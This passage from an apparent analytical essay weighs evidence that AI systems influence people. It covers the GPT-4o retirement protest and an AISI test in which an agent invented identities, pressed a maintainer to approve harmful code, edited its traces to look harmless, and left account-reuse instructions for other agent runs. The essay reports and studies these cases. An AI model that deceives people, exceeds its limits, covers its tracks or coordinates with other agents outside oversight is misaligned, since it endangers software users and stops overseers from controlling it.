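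Others had more ordinary complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Many users wrote about losing, without notice, work routines they had built around GPT-4o, or about having no say in the change. These complaints make it hard to accept the view in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that research on companion chatbots supports reading the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. Some people may have felt attached without saying so publicly, but the posts suggest that a good part of the movement consisted of dissatisfied customers.

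Customer complaints can save a product that has no aims of its own. In 1985, Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe within three months of replacing it, after many customers complained. Showing that GPT-4o manipulated its users into defending it would require logs in which it asked them to protest or returned to the subject after they had moved on. No evidence of a plan has come to light, but the studies of the campaign looked at public posts, not private conversations, so they can't settle whether GPT-4o did this.

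A model could influence people in ways that matter without pursuing any goal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a company trains a model partly on what users like, some users may become attached to it, which would make the model harder to withdraw even when the company has good safety reasons. If this happened with every popular model, companies would tend to keep the models that inspire the most attachment.

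The campaign is weak evidence for the fourth premise. A system with a long-term plan would need to stay in use, and the campaign shows that users can help with this for a while, but it kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for only about six more months. It gave GPT-4o no money, no access to computers and no control over the decision. The users who defended GPT-4o had their own reasons, and they might have been much less willing to do something else for it.

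### An agent and a software maintainer

The clearest known example of directed influence, in which a system writes to get the reader to do a particular thing, comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. The institute gave a cybersecurity challenge to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a real, publicly used software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

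The agent kept working towards the same act and changed its approach when it met resistance. None of the published chatbot logs shows this as clearly, although the missions that Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas come closest. AISI had set the goal of solving the challenge, and the agent turned to deception to reach it without being told to.

The incident therefore bears on the second and third premises more directly than any of the chatbot cases do. The agent chose its target for his position, not for any weakness, and tried to get him to do a specific thing. The incident also bears on the fourth premise, because one person can approve code in a few minutes and that code can then reach everyone who installs the software. A man waiting at a cargo hub can't give a system that kind of reach. The attempt failed at the first premise, since the maintainer read the text and did not comply.

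This behaviour appears to have been uncommon in AISI's tests, even under conditions that favoured it. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most during one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its intended limits, but agents also exceeded them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

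The agent was also not strictly text-only, because it could open accounts and send files. Only its attempt to persuade the maintainer depended on him reading and believing what it wrote.

The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper as saying it is uncertain whether the agent understood that the maintainer was real, and AISI says its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. If the agent thought it was in an exercise, its behavior would be less alarming as a sign of what the model is disposed to do, but this would make no difference to the maintainer, who received the same messages either way.

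Most of the public information comes from AISI, which was investigating its own test. GitHub, the site where the agent approached the maintainer, confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, but said it intended for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to review the incident.

Ordinary caution defeated one of the strongest models available, as sceptics can fairly point out. But AISI wrote that some of the attempts had come close to succeeding, and that alert people, not a dependable technical safeguard, had stopped them. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often such attempts would fail, because it would be no surprise even if half of all maintainers would have approved the code.

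Separate runs of the agents also cooperated. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. This bears on the reply about scale, because a billion separate conversations don't amount to a plan unless something connects them, and here the agents made a connection that AISI had not intended.

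The agent approached the maintainer as a stranger who wanted something, and checking strangers' code was part of his job. Torres and Soelberg, by contrast, had been confiding in ChatGPT and asked it what was true. A system that had that kind of trust and also pursued its own aim would be a much harder test of the any-channel argument, and no published case clearly has both. Chatbot companies could look for such a case in their logs. If a model were pursuing an aim across many conversations, it might be giving unrelated users suggestions that fitted together, and nobody reading only one of them would notice.
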